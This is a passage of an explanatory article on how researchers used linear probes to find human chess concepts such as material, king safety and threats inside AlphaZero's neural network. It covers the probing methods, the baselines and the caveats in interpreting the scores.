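# Human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network: where they are encoded and when they emerge in training

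## What is AlphaZero, and why look for human chess concepts inside it?

AlphaZero is a program that the AI company DeepMind introduced in late 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learned chess from little beyond the rules. It had no human games, opening book or hints about what makes a position good, and it began by playing random moves. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that the program had played a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155 games, losing six and drawing the rest.

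Stockfish 8, the version of the chess engine from those years, scored a position by adding up features that people had written by hand, such as pawn structure and king safety, each multiplied by a tuned weight. Anyone can read the code to see what Stockfish counts as a safe king. AlphaZero's knowledge, by contrast, is in a neural network with 27.6 million parameters (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*), and no programmer chose any of those numbers to represent a chess concept.

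*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) measures whether AlphaZero's network contains anything that corresponds to many human chess ideas, such as king safety. A revised version appeared under the same title in PNAS in 2022. To understand these measurements, we first need to know how AlphaZero learns.

### The loop between network and search

AlphaZero has two parts, a neural network and a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). The network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every possible next move, and a number between -1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) for the expected result of the game. The move probabilities are called the policy prior because the network produces them before any search. MCTS then uses the network to explore possible continuations before AlphaZero chooses a move.

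A search consists of many short simulations. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search uses the result to update its running average for every move along the line. At each fork, the simulation takes the move with the highest total of two terms. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, writes the rule for a recent system of the AlphaZero type essentially as follows:

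Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average result that move a has produced in position s, P(s, a) is the network's prior for that move, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts visits to the move, and c is a constant (1.5 in Braun's system). The second term is a bonus for moves with high priors and few visits. Suppose a position has had 100 visits. A favourite with a prior of 0.6 and 50 visits gets a bonus of about 0.18, while an outsider with a prior of 0.1 and two visits gets 0.5. The search will visit the outsider next unless the favourite's average result is better by more than 0.32.

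In this way the search can override the network's initial ranking of moves. Braun gives the example of a move that wins a pawn. The network initially ranks it above the alternatives, but the search finds a dangerous reply, the move's average drops, and later simulations go to a safer alternative. When the search stops, each move's share of the visits becomes its new probability. These new probabilities usually pick "much stronger moves" than the raw network does, according to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, their paper on AlphaZero's direct predecessor, the Go program AlphaGo Zero.

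The difference is large. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a gap of 200 points means that the stronger side should score about 75%. In a tournament between chess programs, Ruoss and colleagues rated AlphaZero at 1777 when it simply played the network's favourite move, at 1992 when it relied on the value estimates alone, and at 2470 with 400 simulations per move. The gap of almost 700 points between the first figure and the last corresponds to an expected score of about 98%. Braun's much smaller network went from 1,658 points without search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. (The two sets of ratings come from different scales, so only the gaps within each set mean anything.)

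Training exploits this difference. AlphaZero plays both sides of a game, with a search before every move, and stores each position along with the search's probabilities π and the final result z, which is 1, 0 or -1. The network, whose outputs are p for the moves and v for the expected result, then adjusts its parameters θ to reduce the loss that Silver and colleagues define:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

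The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from the search's, and the third keeps the parameters small (its c is a different constant from the one in the search rule). As the network moves towards the search's choices, it gives the next search a better starting point, that search finds better moves, and the cycle repeats. The rules of chess alone decide who has won a finished game, which ties the training to actual results. The loss does not reward playing like a human or thinking in human terms. It does train the network to predict in one pass what the search would find with several hundred simulations, which matters for the later question of whether the network itself looks ahead.

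### What the network looks like

The network's input is a stack of 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid with one entry per square. Fourteen planes describe a single position: six for the player's piece types, six for the opponent's, and two for repetitions. AlphaZero receives the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112 planes. The other seven encode the side to move, castling rights and two move counters. The planes always show the board from the point of view of the player to move.

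Twenty residual blocks follow. Each takes an 8×8×256 array, computes a correction to it, adds the correction to what it received, and passes the sum on. In the notation of McGrath and colleagues' preprint, with zˡ for the numbers after block l:

zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹))

The function gˡ consists of two convolutions, which compute new numbers for each square from the numbers for that square and its immediate neighbours. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. For a given position, each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 numbers, called activations.

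A convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to detect that a bishop in one corner attacks a rook in the opposite corner. Every block outputs an array of the same shape, so researchers can run the same test at each of the twenty depths and compare the results.

The network ends in two "heads", which both take their input only from block 20, the last block. The policy head outputs an 8×8×73 array, with 73 ways of leaving each of the 64 squares. That makes 4,672 conceivable moves, most of which are illegal in any given position. The value head outputs the expected result of the game. Because the heads read only block 20, anything computed in block 5 can influence a move only through the blocks in between.

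### The training runs

The original AlphaZero trained on chess for 700,000 steps, each a single update of its parameters. It played 44 million games against itself in about nine hours on several thousand of Google's specialised chips. McGrath and colleagues trained the system again from scratch for one million steps, a number they call arbitrary. Each step used a batch of 4,096 positions drawn from the latest million, with at most about 30 from any one game because neighbouring positions are too similar.

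During self-play, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move. A copy of the network in training generated the games, and the system replaced it with a newer copy every 1,000 training steps. The preprint calls the copies saved at these points checkpoints. They allow researchers to trace how the network changed, since the checkpoint from step 16,000, for example, can be examined as if training had stopped there. Much of the interesting change happens around step 32,000, about 3% of the way through training.

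Without added randomness, such a system would tend to repeat the same few games, so the set-up mixed random noise into the priors and, for the first thirty plies (a ply is a move by one player), drew moves at random in proportion to their visit counts. In 80% of games a side resigned once its expected score fell to 5% or less, and the rest continued to the end. McGrath and colleagues also repeated the training from different random starting points, or seeds, which helps show whether a result comes from the method or from chance in a single run.

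### The chess terms

The concepts in the study range from beginner's basics to fairly intricate judgements. Beginners learn *piece values*: a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. *Material* is the total value of a side's pieces, so winning a rook for a bishop gains two points. A player who still has both bishops, one on light squares and one on dark, has the *bishop pair*, which most players consider worth a little more than six points.

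*Mobility* measures how freely the pieces can move, and Stockfish bases it on the number of squares they attack. *King safety* describes how exposed a king is. Stockfish's version depends on factors such as the enemy pieces attacking squares around the king and the pawns sheltering it. A *threat* is something harmful the opponent could do next, such as capturing an undefended piece. The most serious is a mate threat, where the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn.

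A *pin* holds a piece in place because moving it would expose a more valuable piece behind it (the study counts only pins against the king, where moving the piece is illegal). In a *fork*, one piece attacks two more valuable ones at once, and the opponent can usually save only one. A *passed pawn* is one that no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far side of the board, where it may become a queen. The *opening* is the first phase of the game, for which players have named and analysed many sequences of moves. Chess notation numbers the moves, so "1. e4" means White begins by moving a pawn to e4.

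Each of these except the opening can be written as a small piece of code that takes a position and returns a number or a yes or no. McGrath and colleagues use "concept" in this sense. Such a concept captures less than what a grandmaster means by king safety, but a computer can check it across 100,000 positions.

### Why AlphaZero was a telling test

Researchers had already found human-like features inside neural networks. Some image classifiers contain single neurons that respond to snow or to mountain tops, and some language models encode the grammatical structure of sentences. But people took the photographs, wrote the sentences and chose the classifiers' categories, so the networks may have merely picked up human concepts from human material. McGrath and colleagues also suggest that such networks may be easier to interpret because they are relatively simple, as none of the examples they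 cite performed better than people.

AlphaZero makes it possible to distinguish two explanations for human-like features in a chess network, because it never saw a human game. If the features come from human data, AlphaZero should lack them. If they come from the task, it should still develop them, because anything that learns to win at chess has reason to keep track of material or of attacks on the king. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's related Go program, would not have been suitable for this test because they started out on thousands of games between human players, as Silver and Hassabis recall in *AlphaGo Zero* (2017).

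AlphaZero's games already hinted that it had learned human chess concepts. Silver and colleagues wrote that it had discovered familiar openings, king safety and pawn structure for itself, and that it seemed to give less weight to material than people do. But keeping the king safe helps win games, so strong play will look like concern for the king to a human observer, whatever happens inside the program. Games alone therefore cannot settle how the network represents a position.

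McGrath and colleagues also had a practical motive. Analyzing a network in detail is slow, and they argue that it is unlikely to produce useful results if the network's internal quantities are unrelated to human ideas. Searching for known concepts takes less effort and shows whether the detailed analysis is worth starting. They suggest that if human-understandable concepts exist in AlphaZero, they probably exist in other strong networks too. This inference seems the weakest part of their argument, because the rules of chess determine much of what matters in a position for both people and machines, and many other domains have no such rules.

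The word "superhuman" applies to AlphaZero with its search, but McGrath and colleagues studied the network without it. The moves they analyse are the network's priors, which need not be the moves that the full program would play. They chose this approach because they wanted to study the "intuitive" side of the program's chess, as the preprint puts it, rather than the long calculations. Any human concept found in the network is therefore found in a much weaker player than the full program, as the ratings above show.

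### The study and its authors

The PNAS version has nine authors, mostly from DeepMind and Google. They include Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Been Kim, who had earlier helped develop a method for locating human concepts in image classifiers. Another author, Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, judged how AlphaZero's style of play changed during training.

Their work has three parts. The first and largest uses probes, which are small linear models trained to predict a human concept from the network's activations. The second tracks how AlphaZero's play changes during training, especially its choice of opening moves, and compares it with the record of human play. The third starts without a list of concepts and uses statistical methods to break the activations into recurring patterns, to see whether any are recognisable.

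Outsiders can check only part of this. The authors publicly released their data on opening moves and the patterns from the third line of work, but wrote in PNAS that sharing the code, the network's weights or the activation data would be "technically infeasible at present". Researchers without access to DeepMind's systems therefore cannot train new probes on these networks, and independent tests have to rely on other game-playing programs.

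## How do you test whether a network holds a chess concept?

The method comes from research on images. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) tested how much an image classifier relied on a concept such as "striped" when it labelled a picture a zebra. They ran pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures through the network and recorded the activations at one layer. Then they trained a linear classifier to tell the two groups of activations apart. This classifier separates the groups with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to the boundary, pointing from "not striped" to "striped", is called a *concept activation vector*. They then calculated whether a small push in that direction would raise the network's zebra score. Because even a meaningless set of pictures produces some direction, they typically repeated the training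 500 times with different random pictures and kept only concepts with a consistent effect.

McGrath and colleagues used the first step but not the second. Their probe scores therefore measure what the activations contain, not whether AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. They also specified concepts differently, using code that chess programmers had already written for many chess ideas, so they didn't have to collect examples of, say, "unsafe king" by hand.

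### From a position to a number

Formally, a concept is a function of the network's input, z⁰. The bishop pair is a simple case:

c(z⁰) = 1 if the side to move has a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise

Mobility is much more complicated. To score it, Stockfish 12, a 2020 version of the engine, first marks out a "mobility area" for each side. This area excludes squares that enemy pawns attack, as well as squares occupied by the side's own king, queen, pieces that shield the king from attack, and pawns that are blocked or have barely advanced. The code then counts how many squares in the area each knight, bishop, rook and queen attacks. It counts squares that bishops and rooks would attack if queens weren't in the way, and it credits a pinned piece only with squares along the line of the pin.

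Stockfish converts the count into a score using a table that gives one value for the middle game and another for the endgame for each count. In the engine's internal units, a knight that attacks no squares in the area gets −62 in the middle game, a knight with two gets −12, one with six gets 22, and one with eight gets 33. The first two squares therefore add 50 units, while the last two add 11. A rook with 14 squares gets 62 in the middle game but 172 in the endgame. The engine then adds up the values for each side and subtracts one total from the other.

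The result combines facts about the board, such as which squares a knight attacks, with a programmer's opinion of how much those facts matter. A probe has to match both to score perfectly.

### The 209 concepts

McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8 and wrote 116 of their own. The Stockfish concepts derive from 13 terms in its evaluation: material, imbalance, pawns, knights, bishops, rooks, queens, mobility, king safety, threats, passed pawns, space and the total score. A term can describe White, Black or the difference between them. It can also have a middle-game value, an endgame value or a "phased" value, which blends the two according to how far the game has progressed. Some terms do not come in all nine versions, so there are 93 concepts rather than 117. The main results use the phased differences because Stockfish's own evaluation uses them. The label "threats_t_ph"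 means the total (t), phased (ph) value for threats.

AlphaZero's input represents the board from the point of view of the player to move, so the study uses "mine" and "opponent's" in place of "White" and "Black".

| Concept | Origin | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Imbalance | Stockfish 8 | A number comparing the two sides' combinations of pieces; two bishops count for more than a bishop and a knight |
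| Space | Stockfish 8 | A number based on the safe squares for knights and bishops on the four central files, on ranks 2 to 4 |
| Threats | Stockfish 8 | A number combining several dangers, such as undefended pieces and pawn advances that would attack a bigger piece |
| Total score | Stockfish 8 | A number for the whole position, combining all the other terms |
| Knight fork | Custom | Yes if an unpinned knight attacks two pieces from among the enemy's rooks, queen and king |
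| Contested open file | Custom | Yes if both sides have a rook or queen on the same pawnless file |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | Custom | The number of a side's pawns on squares of the same colour as its only bishop |

The custom concepts are mostly narrower than Stockfish's. Many concern pawns, and others are about whether a side can give check, capture the queen or capture something on a particular square. A small group, covering eight squares, records whether a capture happened there on the next move of the recorded game. These do not quite fit the definition, because the position does not fully determine what the human player chose to do. Even a perfect reading of the board could not predict them every time.

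McGrath and colleagues chose Stockfish 8, a 2016 engine, because *Game Changer*, a 2019 book by Sadler and Regan, had compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail, and they wanted to connect their results with the book's observations. The older version also has the advantage of a hand-written evaluation. Stockfish relied on one from 2008 until version 12, when a small neural network became its main evaluation, according to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025). Using that network's score as a concept would have meant explaining one neural network with another. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, which examines the chess network Leela, also uses the terms from Stockfish 8. It treats them as readable functions of a position, not as the truth about who is better, so the engine's strength does not matter.

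### The positions

McGrath and colleagues took the positions from 100,000 human games, drawn at random from the archive of ChessBase, a chess database company. For every position, they calculated the value of each concept and recorded AlphaZero's activations. They wrote each position as a line of text in a standard notation and removed duplicates, which are common because many games begin with the same moves.

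For concepts with a range of values, the researchers sampled 100,000 positions to train the probes, 30,000 to choose the strength of a penalty explained below, and 30,000 for the final test. For yes/no concepts, they picked equal numbers of positions with and without the concept. Some of these concepts are rare, so the smallest training set had only 50,363 positions.

The probes use the same positions from human games for every checkpoint, although AlphaZero never trained on human games. AlphaZero's own games changed as it trained. If the probes had used each checkpoint's own games, a change in a probe's score could have come from new kinds of position rather than a change in the network.

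The positions were split into training and test sets individually, not by game. With 160,000 positions from 100,000 games, a test position will often come from the same game as a training position. The two will usually be many moves apart, so this probably inflates the scores only a little, but splitting by game would have avoided the overlap.

### The probe

For a concept with a range of values, the probe computes a weighted sum of the activations z after some block:

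g(z) = w · z + b

It has one weight in w for each of the 16,384 activations, plus a constant b. For a yes/no concept, the probe passes this sum through the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b to make the following quantity as small as possible over N positions, while AlphaZero's own parameters stay fixed:

(1/N) Σ (g(zₙ) − cₙ)² + λ(‖w‖₁ + |b|)

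The first part is the average squared error, where cₙ is the true value of the concept in position n. The second is an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute values of all the weights. McGrath and colleagues chose λ separately for each probe, from 0.003, 0.006 and 0.01 for concepts with a range of values and from 0.01 and 0.1 for yes/no concepts.

The probe needs the L1 penalty because it has so many weights. With 100,000 training positions, there are only about six positions per weight, and about three for the rarest yes/no concept. Without the penalty, the probe could use thousands of irrelevant activations to fit chance patterns in the training set. The penalty makes the probe sparse, meaning that most of its weights are exactly zero.

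A case with one activation shows why. If we scale the activation to have mean 0 and variance 1, call its covariance with the concept ρ, and leave out the constant b, the loss is a fixed amount plus w² − 2ρw + λ|w|. For positive ρ, the best weight is ρ − λ/2 when that is above zero, and exactly zero otherwise. With λ = 0.1, an activation with ρ = 0.30 gets a weight of 0.25, while one with ρ = 0.04 gets a weight of zero. A penalty on the *square* of the weight would give the second activation a weight of about 0.036, so a probe with that penalty would keep thousands of tiny weights. However, a sparse probe may miss information spread thinly over many activations.

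A weighted sum leaves the probe little room to calculate the concept itself. A larger probe might find more, but the board contains everything needed to calculate king safety, so a big enough probe could learn the calculation even if AlphaZero had never done any of it. Some later work uses both kinds of probe. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) applied three probing methods to another chess program, including L1-penalised logistic regression and a small non-linear network, and found the same overall trend with each.

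McGrath and colleagues trained a new probe for every combination of concept, block and checkpoint. With 209 concepts, 20 blocks and the raw input, that makes 4,389 probes per checkpoint.

### Two kinds of score

For concepts with a range of values, the score is the coefficient of determination, r²:

r² = 1 − Σ(cₘ − gₘ)² / Σ(cₘ − c̄)²

Here cₘ is the true value in test position m, gₘ is the probe's prediction, and c̄ is the average true value. The fraction compares the probe's squared errors with those of someone who always guesses the average. Suppose that five positions have the following mobility scores (all the numbers are invented):

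| Position | True value | Prediction | Squared error | Squared distance from the average (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −10 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | −10 | −15 | 25 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 25 | 100 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 100 | 400 |
| Sum | | | 250 | 1,000 |

The score, r², is 1 − 250/1,000 = 0.75. Perfect predictions would give 1, and always guessing the average would give 0. A probe that does worse than guessing the average gets a negative score. For example, predicting 20 for all five positions would give −2.

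The score also depends on how much the concept varies. If the true values were half as far apart (−10, −5, 0, 5 and 10) and the errors stayed the same, r² would drop from 0.75 to 0. So a lower r² for one concept than for another doesn't necessarily mean larger errors.

For yes/no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus one. (The formula printed in the preprint omits the division by the number of test positions, apparently by mistake.) If the king is in check in five of ten positions, a probe that is right about nine of them has an accuracy of 0.9 and a score of 0.8, and one that is right about five scores 0. The test needs equal numbers of yes and no positions. If only 2% of positions had a mate threat, a probe that always answered no would be 98% accurate and would score 0.96, instead of the 0 it scores in a balanced test.

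Balanced tests make rare concepts look easier to detect than they would be in ordinary play. A probe that is right 90% of the time, whether the concept is present or absent, scores well on a balanced test, at 0.8. But if the concept occurs in only ten of 1,000 positions, the same probe would find nine of the ten and raise 99 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 12 would be correct.

McGrath and colleagues put both scores on a scale where 0 is uninformed guessing and 1 is perfection, which they say allows direct comparison. That claim seems too strong, because the yes/no score is more lenient than r². In a balanced test, a probe that is wrong in a share e of positions scores 1 − 2e. Computing r² from its final yes/no answers, coded as 0 and 1, would give 1 − 4e, because a balanced yes/no concept has a variance of ¼. At 90% accuracy, the yes/no score is 0.8 and r² is 0.6. A higher score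 for check than for mobility therefore doesn't necessarily mean that AlphaZero represents check better.

### What to compare a score with

We can infer little from a score of 0.8 about what the network has learned unless we know how well a probe could do without the network. The first comparison is with a linear model of the raw input, which can only give each piece on each square a fixed number of points and add them up. That is enough for some concepts, such as the bishop pair. The model can give each of a side's bishops one point and check whether the total is above 1.5, which fails only in the rare cases where the side has promoted a pawn to a bishop. It can't reliably detect whether a side can capture the queen, because the points a rook should get on a given square depend on where the queen is and what stands between them. A high score after block 10 is therefore more informative for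 queen captures than for the bishop pair.

The second comparison is with an untrained network. The input has 8 × 8 × 119 = 7,616 numbers, and even random parameters turn these into 16,384 numbers, each combining information from several neighbouring squares. Some of these combinations may help a probe by chance. Probing the network at training step 0 shows how much of a score comes from this expansion and how much from training.

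As a third baseline, McGrath and colleagues replaced the concepts with random labels, and the scores were zero everywhere. In the preprint, they explain that this control rules out probes that merely separate arbitrary points. It is a weak test because each position gets its own random number, unrelated to any other, so nothing a probe memorises in training can help it on new positions. Even a very powerful probe would score about zero, which makes the control useful mainly as a check for errors in the procedure.

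### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a stricter test while studying probes that predict parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, a language model. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. The tags mean nothing, but a probe can memorise them in training and apply them to new sentences that contain the same words. High accuracy on this control task therefore shows that the probe is good at memorising. Hewitt and Liang define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

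A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units was about as accurate on the real tags (97.3%) but reached 92.8% on the random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5. This supports the choice of a linear probe for AlphaZero, though even the linear probe memorised a good deal. Most of the further restrictions that Hewitt and Liang tried, including a penalty on squared weights, could raise selectivity with little loss of accuracy. They did not test the L1 penalty, but it should work similarly.

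A control task for chess could assign a random yes or no to each of the 64 squares where the king might stand. A probe could learn this rule from the training positions and apply it to new ones. Real concepts offer similar shortcuts. A castled king on g1 is usually safer than a king on e4, so a probe for king safety could get part of its score by learning an average for each square, without detecting any attackers. McGrath and colleagues report no control task of this type, but their comparison with the raw input partly controls for such shortcuts, since a probe on the input can use them too.

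That comparison would miss some problems, because a probe can memorise more easily at some depths than at others. In ELMo, Hewitt and Liang found that accuracy was slightly higher at the first layer than at the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was higher at the second (31.4 against 26.0). They attribute this to the word itself being easier to identify from the first layer. The AlphaZero study compares 20 blocks by their scores alone, so small differences between blocks deserve little weight.

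Researchers still use selectivity, often with controls designed around a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a language model's written reasoning succeeds when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states from the same point in the reasoning. All 50 main probes outperformed this control. An equivalent control for mobility would shuffle the scores among positions with the same pieces on the board, because a side with more pieces usually has more mobility. Any advantage the real probe kept over that control would have to come from something other than counting pieces.

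*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the reliability of control tasks. It tested a method that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the worst of the methods compared by selectivity, but the paper's other tests contradicted that ranking. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe rather than from information already in the network. In the king-square example, AlphaZero may well encode the king's square because it is useful for play, and a high control score would partly reflect that.

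### How can a network add information?

It is puzzling that a probe would do better after block 10 than on the raw input, because the input fully determines every concept that is a function of the position. By the data processing inequality, a computation's output can't contain more information about a concept than its input does, so AlphaZero's blocks can lose information about king safety but can't create any.

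*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer with limited computing power can extract. Its example is an intercepted message in code. In classical information theory, the encrypted text contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, because unlimited computing power could decode it. For an observer with ordinary computing power, it contains almost none. Decoding the message adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the information usable.

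Their definition starts from a set V of prediction rules that the observer is allowed to use. Let H(Y) be the smallest average surprise about Y that any rule in V can achieve without seeing X, and H(Y | X) the smallest with X available. The usable information is the difference:

I(X → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Xu and colleagues measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability (or probability density) that the rule gave to what actually happened. If V contains every possible rule, the definition gives the classical quantity. If V contains only linear predictions with a bell curve of variance ½ around them, the surprise is the squared error plus a constant. Without X, the best prediction is the average, with an expected squared error equal to the variance of Y. With X, it is the best linear fit. The constants cancel, which leaves:

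I(X → Y) = variance of Y − squared error of the best linear fit = r² × variance of Y

In the invented mobility example, the variance is 1,000/5 = 200 and the average squared error is 250/5 = 50. If that were the best linear fit, the usable information would be 150, or 0.75 × 200. A concept's variance is the same for every block and checkpoint, so a rise in r² means the network has made more information about the concept usable by a linear observer. McGrath and colleagues interpret their scores this way. However, r² matches the share of usable information only for the best linear model, and their sparse probes may fall short of it. The match also doesn't extend to the accuracy scores for yes/no concepts.

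A layer can raise a linear probe's score without adding information, as a tiny network shows. Let a be 1 if White has the bishop pair and b be 1 if Black has it, and suppose that all four combinations are equally common. The concept is "exactly one side has the pair". Although a and b fully determine the concept, the best linear prediction from them is always ½, so r² is 0. Suppose the network then adds one unit of the type AlphaZero uses, h = max(0, a + b − 1), which is 1 only if both sides have the pair. The concept now equals a + b − 2h, and r² rises to 1 because the unit has done the nonlinear step that a linear probe cannot do.

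A linear probe can also score poorly on a concept that the network does encode. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a great deal of information about something but offer little to a linear observer if it encodes that information in a highly non-linear form. If the score falls in later blocks, they may therefore have discarded the concept or stored it differently, and the probe cannot distinguish the two.

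### Reading a what-when-where plot

For each concept, the study arranges the scores in a grid, with network depth along one axis and training steps along the other. McGrath and colleagues call the result a *what-when-where plot*: *what* concept the network encodes, *when* in training it appears, and *where* in the network. A much reduced version, again with invented numbers, might look like this:

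| Training step | Raw input | Block 5 | Block 10 | Block 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 64,000 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

Two of the baselines are at the edges of the grid. The raw-input column is the same at every step because training doesn't change the board. The top row is the untrained network, whose random parameters raise the score only from 0.10 to at most 0.15. Scores well above these values come from training.

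The column for block 10 shows that the concept becomes readable mostly between training steps 16,000 and 64,000. Across the row for step 64,000, the score climbs until block 10 and then stays about level, so the concept becomes readable in the first half of the network. In the last row, the score falls from 0.75 at block 10 to 0.40 at block 20. The two heads take input only from block 20, so they get the concept in a less accessible form than it had at block 10, if they get it at all.

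The plots have no threshold above which a concept counts as present. Sharp rises are easier to interpret than absolute levels, because only the network changes while the positions and the training procedure stay the same. McGrath and colleagues repeated the whole analysis for a second seed to guard against quirks of a single run.

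## Which concepts can be read out, and in which blocks?

In AlphaZero's well-trained network, probe scores for most concepts are low on the raw input, rise steeply over the early blocks, and level off, typically after block 10 of 20 (McGrath et al., PNAS). Probes on the untrained network also score low, so the rise comes from training.

Some concepts depart from this course. The table covers the main cases that the preprint and the PNAS version discuss.

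| Concept | Score across the trained network |
|---|---|
| Stockfish's total score | Rises to more than 0.75 after block 10 |
| Is the side to move in check? | Rises over the early blocks |
| Can the side to move capture the enemy queen? | Rises over the early blocks to a high level |
| Could the opponent give checkmate in one move? | Rises through the whole network |
| Number of pieces on one side | High from the raw input onwards |
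| Difference between the two sides' piece counts | Low at the input, then rises with depth |
| Stockfish's threats | Rises over the early blocks to a fairly low peak, then falls |
| Stockfish's imbalance | Peaks early, then falls; not readable from block 20 |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | Low at every depth |

In the preprint, the r² for Stockfish's total score after ten blocks is above 0.75 from training step 64,000 onwards, so the probe's typical error is at most half the typical variation in the score. Some agreement is unsurprising, because AlphaZero is trained to predict game results, and any good judge of positions will often agree with Stockfish about who is winning. Material probably explains much of the agreement, since a missing rook changes Stockfish's total score more than most weaknesses in king safety or pawn structure do.

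In the fully trained network, the probe for Stockfish's score surprisingly does best at block 10, even though the value head, which produces AlphaZero's own evaluation, takes its input only from block 20. The second half of the network evidently does something other than refine a Stockfish-like score for the value head.

Check and queen captures are facts about possible moves, since a king is in check if an enemy piece could take it. Because these scores rise over several blocks, McGrath and colleagues conclude that the early part of the network computes potential moves. Stockfish's threats term, which adds up many dangers of this kind, is harder to read. They suggest that AlphaZero may weight the various threats differently from Stockfish, or that it may spread the information over so many activations that the L1 penalty stops the probe from collecting it. They lean partly towards the second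 explanation, because probes can read specific threats such as queen captures accurately. However, this comparison is weaker than it looks, because the specific threats are yes/no concepts, which are scored more leniently than with r².

### Counting pieces

A linear probe can easily count one side's pieces from the raw input. McGrath and colleagues found that the difference between the two sides' counts becomes readable only after training, and more so in deeper blocks, even though a linear probe should be able to compute it from the input by giving the opponent's pieces negative weights. They attribute this to the L1 penalty, and a rough calculation shows how the penalty could have this effect.

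To count one side's pieces exactly, excluding the king, a probe on the input needs a weight of 1 for each type of piece on each square where it can stand. Pawns can stand on 48 squares and the other four types on 64, which makes 304 weights. At the smallest λ in the study, 0.003, the penalty on these weights is 304 × 0.003 ≈ 0.9. Computing the difference between the two sides' counts takes 608 weights, with a penalty of about 1.8.

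The weights are worth that penalty only if they reduce the squared error by more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the number of pieces on one side has a variance of 12, because it shrinks steadily over a game, while the difference between the sides has a variance of only 1, because they usually lose pieces at about the same rate. Counting one side exactly then removes an error of 12 and adds a penalty of 0.9. Counting the difference exactly removes an error of 1 but adds a penalty of 1.8, so guessing the average every time would be better. The best probe for the difference uses smaller and fewer weights and captures only part of it. If a later block held the difference in a single activation, one weight would be enough, and the penalty would be 0.003.

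McGrath and colleagues therefore conclude that the later blocks encode the material difference fairly compactly. This is a finding about the network, which did not have to gather the information in one place. For most concepts, a rising curve shows that the early blocks do something that no linear probe could do from the board. But an unpenalised linear probe could have read the difference in piece counts from the input, so the rise for that concept shows only that the network concentrates information that was already linear.

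McGrath and colleagues find it striking that sparse probes can predict many concepts accurately from a small fraction of the activations in a block. They infer from this that the network's channels (the 256 numbers it holds for each square) specialise in distinct functions that align to some degree with human concepts.

### The failures are mostly about pawns

Some concepts score close to zero at every depth, and others peak at a low score. Pawn concepts are overrepresented among these. One example is the number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, which chess teachers use to explain a "bad bishop". A bishop on light squares has little room to move if its own pawns occupy many of them.

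McGrath and colleagues suspect that the L1 penalty caused this failure too. A position usually contains more pawns than pieces of any other type, so a probe may need to combine more activations to describe the pawns. If that is right, probes with a weaker penalty should do much better, and we can learn little about AlphaZero from the failure.

Another possibility is that AlphaZero has no use for the bad-bishop count, which requires working out the colour of the bishop's square and then checking pawns all over the board against it. The network could instead assess the bishop by the squares it can reach, which the human rule of thumb tries to approximate. A low score is compatible with either explanation.

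Some pawn concepts can be read out, however. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) ran similar probes on an open-source network with 20 blocks in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*. They found that pawn concepts, such as doubled pawns (two pawns on the same file), were more strongly represented in the earlier layers. Doubled pawns are a simple pattern on one file, whereas the bad-bishop count involves a relation between pieces that may be far apart.

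### Why it takes several blocks to see a bishop move

The architecture accounts for part of the gradual rise. A convolution reaches only neighbouring squares, so information can travel one square in any direction per convolution, or two per block.

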